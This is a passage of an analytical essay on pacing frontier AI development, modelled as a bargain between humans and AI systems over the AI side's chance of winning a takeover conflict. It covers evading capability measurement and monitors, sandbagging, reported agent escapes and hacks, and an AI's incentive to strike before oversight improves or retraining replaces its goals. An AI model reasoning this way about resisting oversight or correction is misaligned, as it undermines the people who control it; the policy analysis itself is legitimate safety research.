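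This is weak evidence, because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. Part of its better score could come from recognising the audit, and four models are too few to tell. OpenAI has also found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which would leave less reasoning for people to monitor. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's answer that the models used as monitors will improve too. That may be true, but even a better monitor can't read reasoning that a model never writes down.

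A gain can also exist before anyone has trained a model that reveals it. If a rule stops developers from training stronger models but not from improving their methods, unused improvements will accumulate. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company that broke the rule could then catch up very quickly, and that someone could steal the methods in the meantime. Measurements of existing models would stay flat while the potential next jump grew. To detect that growth, an assessor would have to follow small experiments as well as finished models.

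### Combining the measurements

The three yardsticks fail in different circumstances, which is a good reason to use them together.

| Yardstick | When it is available | Main gains it misses | How a gain could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before and during training | Better algorithms | The developer trains on computers that nobody monitors |
| Perplexity | After pretraining | Reinforcement learning | The developer makes the loss look worse, at almost no cost |
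| Capability index | After all training | Skills that the tests leave out | The developer withholds the model, or the model underperforms |

Suppose compute records would expose a hidden gain 40 percent of the time, perplexity 50 percent and capability tests 60 percent. If the three failed independently, they would all miss a gain 12 percent of the time, so detection would be 88 percent, just above the 87.5 percent needed for peace in the example. But heavy reinforcement learning on a small model can escape both the compute threshold and the perplexity measurement. If compute records missed every gain that perplexity missed, detection would fall to 80 percent, and the bargaining model would still predict conflict about four times in five.

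A new measure is most useful if it detects what existing ones miss. Anthropic proposes also tracking whether models can evade monitoring and what share of AI research they do themselves. Tracking that share would help detect gains from better algorithms, which compute records miss entirely.

Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of its position, and other companies may be less willing to accept this. An auditor with full access could limit what competitors learn by reporting only whether a model had exceeded an agreed level. Others would then have to trust the auditor, who would need the right to report a breach without the developer's permission.

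## Writing limits and pauses that serve this purpose

Developers must agree on a capability level before an auditor can report that a model has exceeded it. To keep a bargain self-enforcing, a pacing commitment would need a measure of the AI side's power, a limit on each increase, a limit on the total, a test for resuming growth after a pause, and a reason for the AI side to believe the commitment. If the AI side doubts it, it may expect a preventive attack and strike first, or it may expect no further growth and so have less reason to cooperate.

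In the running example, a cautious commitment might let the AI side's power rise from 0.05 by 0.0125 a year until it reaches a ceiling of 0.175, which would take ten years. The yearly step is based on the assumption that the AI side takes all the savings from peace. The ceiling is based on an equal split, because patient humans would accept no growth at all under the first assumption.

Real progress is much faster than this allowance. Fable 5.2 scored five points above the previous record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If 14 points are again worth 1.5 units on the logistic scale, a gain of that size would use up more than two years of the allowance.

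The limits that developers have adopted or proposed are meant for safety, and none were designed for bargaining with AI systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". These limits understandably leave out things a bargain would need, but the gaps matter to anyone who wants to adapt them.

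| Measure | What it limits | Ceiling on total growth | What allows growth to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023 version | Training and deployment without matching safeguards | None | Safeguards that meet the policy's standard |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | The start of one pretraining run | None | At least six weeks, and enough progress to satisfy the company |
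| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of each new frontier model for capabilities research | None | The end of the 14 days |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | The release of one model | None | OpenAI moved on to a later model |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Capability relative to people | Yes, but movable and not yet set | Proof of sufficient safeguards |

### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous their abilities were and set security and deployment standards for each level. Anthropic promised to pause training or hold back a model if its abilities advanced faster than these safeguards. It also promised to test for dangerous abilities each time a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold.

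This policy had the clearest test for resuming of any measure in the table. But the fourfold increase only set the interval between tests, and a developer that kept meeting the standards could keep growing without limit. Safeguards help a bargain only to the extent that they reduce p, the AI side's chance of prevailing. A filter that stops customers from asking about biological weapons, for instance, does little to stop an AI system from escaping.

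In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause after less than two and a half years. The cautious commitment above would have to last through ten years of growth and then keep the ceiling in place indefinitely. An AI system deciding whether to rely on human restraint would have to account for the possibility that companies will rewrite their rules, especially under the competitive pressure that more than a thousand AI company employees described in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

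Anthropic still has one stopping rule of a kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That rule depends on the company's beliefs about safety, whereas a bargain with patient humans would require it to stop at a certain level of power even if every model so far had behaved well.

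Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that a company's promise to stop once the situation becomes dangerous is hard to believe. A company gives better evidence that it is serious if it slows down today, despite what it loses by doing so. Westover is thinking of how other companies and governments would judge the company, but an AI system could draw the same inference.

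### Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait

Anthropic's training delay might be this kind of evidence. It postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the decision. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei, who calls the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

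One commenter under that post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it would have anyway. Another replied that such a public statement would be a risky cover story, since an employee could expose it. Both points are reasonable, and outsiders can't tell whether the delay changed Anthropic's plans. This makes the delay weaker evidence of the company's intentions, because restraint is good evidence only if other people can tell that it required giving something up.

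Anthropic is postponing one pretraining run while its research continues, so the delay, even if genuine, has little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. The AI Futures Project's modelling gives a median effect of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers a slight underestimate. The delay could therefore shorten Anthropic's lead by six weeks and still hardly slow the growth of AI power.

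The 14-day wait could do more if Anthropic kept it up. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies, which a government agency could lengthen.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
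|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's models, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that the delay is modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. They note that Amodei had hoped pacing might gain an extra year or two.

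Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that the 14-day waits would total 84 days, assuming six more generations of models and no progress during each wait. Häggström considers even this generous figure hopelessly inadequate and thinks Anthropic should stop unconditionally.

These estimates leave out how the wait helps a bargain. It restricts access to the developer's own computers, where the chance of a takeover is most likely to rise sharply, and gives testers time to learn something before the next step. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong post by annawang (2026), suggests terms that an outsider could check. The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor, and could then use the model only for safety testing until a set number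 of days had passed. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that appear when many agents work together, take longer to find.

The rule would apply to any model family substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer couldn't avoid it by splitting one large improvement into many small ones, because the small ones would add up against the same baseline. But the baseline would rise after every wait, so over many generations the rule would have the same weakness as recalculating the ceiling each time the AI side reaches it. The auditor would therefore also need to compare each model with the original starting point.

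### Why OpenAI shelved a model

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to be a major improvement on its predecessor, especially at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. These covered whether the model stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

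So OpenAI withheld the model because of its behavior. An equally capable but better-behaved model might have gone on sale in October as planned, and would have added the same amount to p. OpenAI also kept everything it had learned by training the model, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

The decision does show that a developer will sometimes give up a valuable release because a system misbehaved, and giving capability in instalments depends on that willingness. The method would work better if OpenAI stated beforehand what conduct would earn a release, so that a system could take this into account.

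In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit for the decision but objects that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. The same objection applies to a bargain, because a company that can withhold a model on its own authority can release the next one the same way.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This comes closest to what a bargain would need, because power is also relative. OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure, which has the weaknesses already described.

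These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. But Altman and Brockman don't say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, concludes that the proposal amounts to no limits.

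Whether Downes is right depends on what would cause the limits to loosen. On the logistic scale, the AI side starts 2.94 units behind humans, and under a ceiling of 0.30 it can come within 0.85 units of them. If human defences improve by one unit, AI systems can gain another unit of capability without raising p above 0.30. A limit on capability can therefore rise while the ceiling on power stays fixed. But if the limit rose whenever a company produced acceptable safeguards, whether or not those safeguards reduced p, the ceiling would soon disappear.

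OpenAI would require companies to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Westover doubts that anyone currently knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on contested judgements while under heavy pressure to approve, and they might end up officially approving dangerous development. An AI system would also find it hard to rely on a limit if nobody could say in advance what proof would lift it.

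Constantin also reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models in September after an agent escaped from an isolated training environment. OpenAI says the pause set it back against competitors. This is better evidence of restraint than a proposal, but it was a response to an incident and doesn't establish what OpenAI would do next time.

### Why a pause leaves the total shift unchanged

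A pause delays the AI side's gain in power but doesn't reduce it unless something else changes in the meantime. Suppose a planned model would raise the AI side's power from 0.05 to 0.35 a year from now. With a discount factor of 0.96 a year, 0.35 is worth 0.336 today, which is above the 0.30 limit for a bargain to hold. A six-week delay reduces the figure to about 0.334, and a three-day delay reduces it by about 0.0001. For discounting alone to bring it down to 0.30, the pause would have to last almost three years. If humans care equally about all future years, no temporary pause would be long enough.

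What people do during the pause matters much more. They can improve their defences, which lowers the AI side's power. They can also build up unused improvements in their training methods, which would make the next model stronger. This is one reason annawang's waiting rule doesn't block training.

The next table shows both effects for a six-week pause. In this example, the AI side's power started at 0.05, is now 0.15, and would reach 0.35 with the next model. Research at the usual rate adds about 0.17 units on the logistic scale in six weeks. Where defences improve, they improve by 0.5 units.

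| What happens during the pause | Power of the existing AI side | Power once the next model arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Only research continues | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Only defences improve | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.28 |

In the second row, the pause has made the bargain harder to keep because the next step has grown. In the last two rows, the pause has brought the AI side below the ceiling of 0.30, entirely because defences have improved. Anthropic is using its delay to work on security, which could help because stronger protection for model weights makes it harder for a system to copy itself elsewhere. No one has published an estimate of how much six weeks of such work would reduce p.

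### When to end a pause

*Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if its progress on safety and security by January is unsatisfactory. Combining a minimum length with a condition is better than setting only a date. But Anthropic judges its own progress, and satisfactory progress could mean many things.

For a bargain to hold, the developer should resume training only if the next model would leave the AI side below the ceiling, given the defences in place when training starts. In the example, defences have to improve by 0.40 units, of which 0.23 brings the planned model down from 0.35 to 0.30 and 0.17 offsets six weeks of research. A developer that tested its November plans against its January defences would resume too soon. If research adds to the next model faster than defences improve, extending the pause makes the problem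 worse unless the developer also slows its research.

The developer would have to check the size of the next step and the plan for later models too. A model that takes the AI side to 0.29 passes the test but leaves almost no room for another.

A fixed date is easy to verify, even for an AI system that can read public announcements, but it arrives whether or not anything has improved. A condition gives the developer a reason to make improvements, but also to judge them generously. The two could be combined if someone other than the developer decided whether the condition had been met. Until risk assessment is more reliable, Westover would prefer cruder rules, such as banning AI models less than six months old from AI research, or limiting the computing power that companies spend on that research to a tenth of its level at the end of 2026. An auditor could check such rules without estimating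 p. Because they would limit the speed of growth, a bargain would still need a ceiling on capability.

### When the AI system is the declining party

Better defences also reduce the power of existing AI systems. The pause then reverses the usual roles, with humans as the rising party and the existing AI system as the party that might prefer to fight before it is too late.

If the system has a 0.15 chance of winning a conflict today, and conflict would destroy 0.2 of the value at stake, then fighting now is worth 0.12 of the stakes to it (0.15 × 0.8). If a year of oversight work cuts its chance of winning to 0.05, fighting will then be worth only 0.04. A peaceful bargain therefore has to give the system at least 0.12 overall, even though it will soon be too weak to demand that much.

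Such a bargain is possible. Today both sides would rather accept any deal that gives the system a share between 0.12 and 0.32 than fight. After the pause, that range is 0.04 to 0.24, so a fixed share between 0.12 and 0.24 is better for both sides than fighting at either time. If the system gets 0.12, humans keep 0.88, compared with the 0.68 they could expect from fighting now.

Humans now have to make the promise that is hard to believe. Once oversight has improved, they could cut the system's share from 0.12 to just over 0.04, and the system would still do better to accept than to fight. If it expects this, it has reason to fight early. At the usual discount factor, fighting today is worth 3 years of total value to the system (0.12 × 25). Waiting would be worth only about 2 years, even if humans gave it everything produced in the first year and its conflict value of 0.04 in every later year.

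Humans could solve this by paying before the system loses power. They would have to put about 8 percent of everything at stake permanently beyond their reach, for example with independent trustees, and pay the system 0.04 a year after that. They might also keep a promise of 0.12 to protect their reputation, if later AI systems could find out how humans had treated earlier ones. This protection would be weak if humans expected complete control over those later systems.

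Developers would have to offer a system even more if they plan to retrain it. If retraining will replace its goals, the system can't count on 0.04 afterwards, because it may no longer want what they promised. Preserving a copy of its present weights might reassure it. A pause also benefits an existing system by delaying its replacement. If it expected to be replaced in six months, a six-week delay would give it about a quarter more time in use.

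Announcing the pause warns the system that its position is about to get worse, so an announcement is safer if it comes with an offer. Keeping the work secret would avoid the warning, but a system that suspected hidden preparations might act on ambiguous signs, as the states in Debs and Monteiro's model do.

The offer humans need to make is smallest while AI systems are weak. For a system with a 1 percent chance of prevailing, roughly the threshold Stastny and his colleagues use for an early schemer, fighting is worth only 0.008 of the stakes. But if the AI side's chance were 0.4 and a year of work during a pause would cut it to 0.05, fighting now would be worth 8 years of the total value to the AI side. Humans could credibly offer at most 6.8, so no bargain could hold. A bargain could hold through such a pause only if the starting chance were no more than about 0.34, so developers who want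 to use a pause to restore close control need to begin it before AI systems become that powerful.

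## Holding the pace while other developers compete

A developer that pauses early enough limits only its own systems, but the AI side's power depends on every developer's systems. Suppose three equally advanced developers have plans that would together raise the AI side's chance of prevailing from 0.05 to 0.35, past the ceiling of 0.30 for patient humans. If each developer's systems would make a separate, independent takeover attempt, each attempt's chance of success would rise from about 0.017 to 0.134. Cancelling one of the three plans would then lower the total to 0.26. But if all the systems would succeed or fail together, because they face the same weak defences, cancelling one plan would leave the total at 0.35.

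Even in the better case, the other two developers would use up the extra room by raising their own chances from 0.134 to 0.156. The developer that held back might also lose customers to them, much as the state between two neighbours in Chadefaux's model becomes more vulnerable to one when it satisfies the other.

### Why competing developers cut safety

The best-known model of this problem is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

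A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers losing as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The parameter μ sets how much ability matters in winning. When it is small, a team can easily win by skipping precautions.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, n being the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance when

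s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this exceeds 1.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, what matters is the leader's advantage over the second team, L. To overtake, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by more than L, so its AI would work with a probability of at most s − L. By losing, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking isn't worthwhile if s − L is no greater than s(1 − e), so the leader can win with a safety level of

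s = L/e.

A leader with twice the advantage can therefore maintain twice the level of safety, up to the maximum of 1. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

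In this table, more enmity and more teams make a disaster more likely, with an exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster slightly, from 0.047 to 0.040, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

More surprisingly, teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about where they stand in the race, because a team that learns the race is close has more reason to cut corners. This is only weak evidence against letting developers inspect one another, since each team chooses its safety level once and so cannot slow down after seeing a rival do so.

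Later work changes some of these assumptions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to an agreement to share extreme profits, which would make losing less costly. *To regulate or not* (2019) spreads the race over many rounds, in which unsafe developers move faster but risk a setback. Because only the unsafe developer suffers the setback, it has a reason for caution that it would lack if most of the harm fell on others.

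### When rivals would rather slow down together

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so". Amodei agreed, but added that a joint pause would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model of two firms that each develop a technology until they decide to stop for good.

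Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's later profits by 2 percent. If that month carries a 1 percent risk of a disaster that ends both firms, the firm will continue even if its rival has stopped. If the risk is 3 percent, the firm would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. Stopping alone would cost it profits without removing the danger, because the risk comes from whichever firm is further ahead.

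In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing no matter what the other does, so an agreement needs penalties. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to a different situation, in which each firm would stop if it trusted the other to stop. Reassurance might be enough in that case.

Reassurance depends on how quickly each firm can see what the other is doing. If firms take too long to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. The same happens if each thinks its rival is likely to be a firm that never stops. Faster detection usually helps, but it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

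In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again instead of having to stop for good. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster can occur only when the most capable system is ahead of it. In one version, where safety advances half as fast as a racing firm, only racing is stable if the danger is low. If the danger is high, keeping pace with safety is stable and endless racing is not. In between, either can be stable. In one example from this middle range, two equally capable firms would each earn about 16 percent more if both kept pace with safety than if both raced. But a firm slightly ahead of its rival would lose about 1.5 percent by slowing down if the rival kept racing.

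So developers that share a serious fear of disaster could keep a slower pace without government intervention. The model includes only harm to the firms' own profits, and concern for anyone else would make pacing easier. But a developer that thinks the danger is small will race even if the others are right to be afraid.

### How much a leader can achieve alone

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a numerical model of a race between three developers. Each decides how much of its computing power to use for making its AI systems more capable. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but all three lose everything if there is a catastrophe. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent.

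A developer will accept a month's delay only if it reduces the accumulated danger enough. Three developers acting together need a reduction worth 0.25 percent, the monthly discount rate. A developer acting alone counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, which triples the figure to 0.75 percent. Its wish to win the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points, so it needs a reduction worth about 8.3 percent.

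The next table shows what happens if one developer cuts its research while the other two respond in their own interest. At full speed, each developer spends 50 percent of its computing power on research.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk of catastrophe if it acts alone | Risk if the same share binds everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
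| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

One developer's restraint achieves 27 to 30 percent of the benefit of a common rule. That is worthwhile, but the company must give up nearly all its research to lower the risk from 75 to 57 percent. These figures are illustrative, and Gan chose the strength of competition so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research. We therefore can't use the model to estimate how competitive the real industry is. A common rule lowers the risk by about 69 percentage points if it starts at 75 percent, and by about 21 if it starts at 25 percent.

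Unilateral restraint can lead rivals in this model to slow down, which is a point in its favor. But Gan finds that small acts of restraint can also make them speed up if the prize is small compared with what else the developers stand to gain.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human participants chose unsafe development more often when their opponent had done so or when they were behind. Both results suggest that a leader's restraint would spread, because slowing down sets a safer example and lets rivals catch up. But the game was idealised, and a company's board may not respond as the participants did.

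The real cases are weaker evidence than they seem that one company will follow another in pausing. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Each company was responding to incidents with its own models. Some people in the industry credited an employee petition published in July.

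### How long a lead lasts

A leader can wait longer if its competitors are far behind. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a useful measure because no developer can withdraw them after release. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best public closed models. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026.

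Tests can make the gap look even smaller. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55 in October, when the best closed model had 58. But developers also have stronger, unreleased models. Anthropic's were about two months ahead of its products, which would put its real lead over open-weight models closer to five months. Its closest American rivals are not as far behind.

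Suppose the leader's systems put the AI side's power, p, at 0.15, progress raises p by 1.5 units a year on the logistic scale, and the most capable system anywhere determines p. If nobody stops, p passes the ceiling of 0.30 in about seven months. If the leader stops and followers three months behind continue at the same rate, p passes the ceiling in about ten months, so stopping delays the crossing only by the length of the leader's lead.

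The followers might not keep up that rate, however. Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, can help followers catch up faster, but it helps much less once they draw level. If distillation supplied half of the followers' progress and they lost that half on reaching the leader's level, p would not pass 0.30 until about 17 months after the leader stopped. The leader's restraint would then delay that point far longer than the simple calculation suggests.

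No one has established how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reports that Chinese developers released little of significance for about two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. We would expect this if they relied on it. But Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro while those defences were in place, and it credits the previous version's large gains to its own architecture. Moonshot has an obvious interest in saying so, and it could have collected useful outputs before the defences were strengthened, so one model doesn't settle the question.

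Amodei has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Willison also quotes Anthropic as saying it never advocated a ban on open-weight models. A developer can protect its lead more completely by keeping its best models private, since outsiders can't train on outputs they never see. But others would then find it harder to tell whether the developer was keeping to an agreed pace.

Gan finds that if every developer published its capability research immediately, they would all slow to the pace a common rule would set, because nobody could get ahead. Current open-weight releases come with a delay and leave much research private, so developers still gain from being first. These releases also let anyone run the systems, including people who have made no promises to an AI system and don't intend to keep promises made by others.

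### The moves toward a shared pace in 2026

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code and warned that AI might soon build its successors without meaningful human oversight. Axios reports that in July OpenAI's Sam Altman said he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace development, and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the *Pacing the Frontier* petition.

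The petition appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to back work with other countries on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei and Pachocki signed it, and their companies endorsed it within hours. The request was for the ability to slow down if necessary, so a company could support the petition without accepting any limit on its next model.

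By September, some demands were more immediate. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on developers to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework at once.

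On 29 September, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, set up an internal team to check that its safety controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't mention the speed of development.

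Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, since each company gains as much from speed as before. Better safety work could still lower the risk. If all three developers in the model raised the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though they would also put more into capability research. With the same share for safety and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4 percent. The accord's lasting value for pacing may be the auditors, who could later check compliance with a limit if the companies agreed on one.

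### Objections to slowing down together

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, welcomed the summer's pauses but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". When a company decides on its own when and for how long to pause, its rivals can't plan around the pause or be sure it happened. This is a strong objection to relying on voluntary pauses and a reason for a shared limit that outsiders can check.

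Other critics fear that government limits would protect established companies. A speed limit could do this, because the leader stays ahead if everyone grows at the same rate. A ceiling on capability favours the leader less. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader may even stop growing while the follower catches up as fast as it can. But each developer that reaches the ceiling adds another set of systems that might attempt a takeover. If the attempts were independent, keeping the chance of at least one at 0.30 would limit each developer's systems to a chance of 0.11 with three developers, and 0.035 with ten. To hold that overall chance steady, a ceiling that is fair to newcomers has to fall as they arrive.

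Slowing down also delays new medicines, cheaper services and other benefits. The financial stakes are large too. According to Axios, roughly 40 percent of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Developers could offset part of the loss by using computing power freed from research to serve more customers with existing models. In Gan's main scenario, the best common rule that delays arrival by no more than a year lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. Most people would accept a year's delay for that, but someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent has much less reason to.

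The objection most relevant to a bargain with AI systems is that careful developers who slow down may let careless ones take the lead. Suppose a system would give the AI side a 0.15 chance (p) of prevailing under its current developer. If a rival's defences are half a unit weaker on the logistic scale, an equally capable system there would raise p to about 0.23. A pause by the careful developer alone could therefore increase p even if the world's most capable system were no more capable than before.

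When American companies and officials argue that a pause would let rivals get ahead, they mainly mean China. This is a good argument against a long pause by American companies alone, but a weaker one against an agreement that includes China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. Whether it does depends on how much worse they think an uncontrolled superintelligence would be than losing to a rival.

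### What inspectors would have to check

A shared pace has to cover models that nobody outside the developer has seen. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a developer that secretly races gains a lead equal to the time before detection multiplied by the difference between full speed and the agreed pace. If the agreed pace is half of full speed, a breach hidden for two months produces a lead of one month of progress at full speed. A breach hidden for six months produces a three-month lead, about the same as the current lead over open-weight models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing evaluators such as METR inside the companies to detect breaches sooner.

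To enforce a rule on research spending, inspectors would also need to tell how much of each company's computing power goes to research and how much to serving customers, since both run on the same chips. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because a model in training spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers. Counting only the largest training runs would miss many of the gains, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the usual threshold. For a bargain with AI systems, inspectors would have to add up the systems' copies, permissions and access to money across all developers, because p depends on the total.

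The companies that signed the White House accord are only some of the developers that matter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most are probably too small to threaten a shared pace today. But better algorithms and distillation reduce the resources a newcomer needs, so inspectors would have to keep adding developers to the list they inspect. Racing also encourages secrecy, according to the same article, so inspection gets harder to arrange the longer the race continues.

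Inspection can work without rivals learning everything about one another. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, exact knowledge of a close rival's capability increases the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer only needs to know whether the other has kept to the agreed pace. An auditor could therefore examine each company's AI models in detail and tell the other companies only whether it had stayed within its limit. The White House accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so they would have to agree separately to share these findings.

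The share of breaches that inspectors must catch depends on the penalty. If a company gains $10 billion from a secret breach that goes undetected and loses $40 billion from one that is caught, inspectors must catch at least one in five to make breaches unprofitable on average. If the penalty is only $10 billion, they must catch at least half.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the penalty for breaking the limit is that everyone goes back to racing. That may be enough to keep two companies to their agreement, but it is a poor way to protect a bargain with AI systems. Every developer would be pushing the AI side's power towards the ceiling at once, and AI systems that expected the agreement to fail would have reason to wait until it did. Fining the company that broke the limit, or cutting its computing power, would punish the breach without speeding up everyone else.
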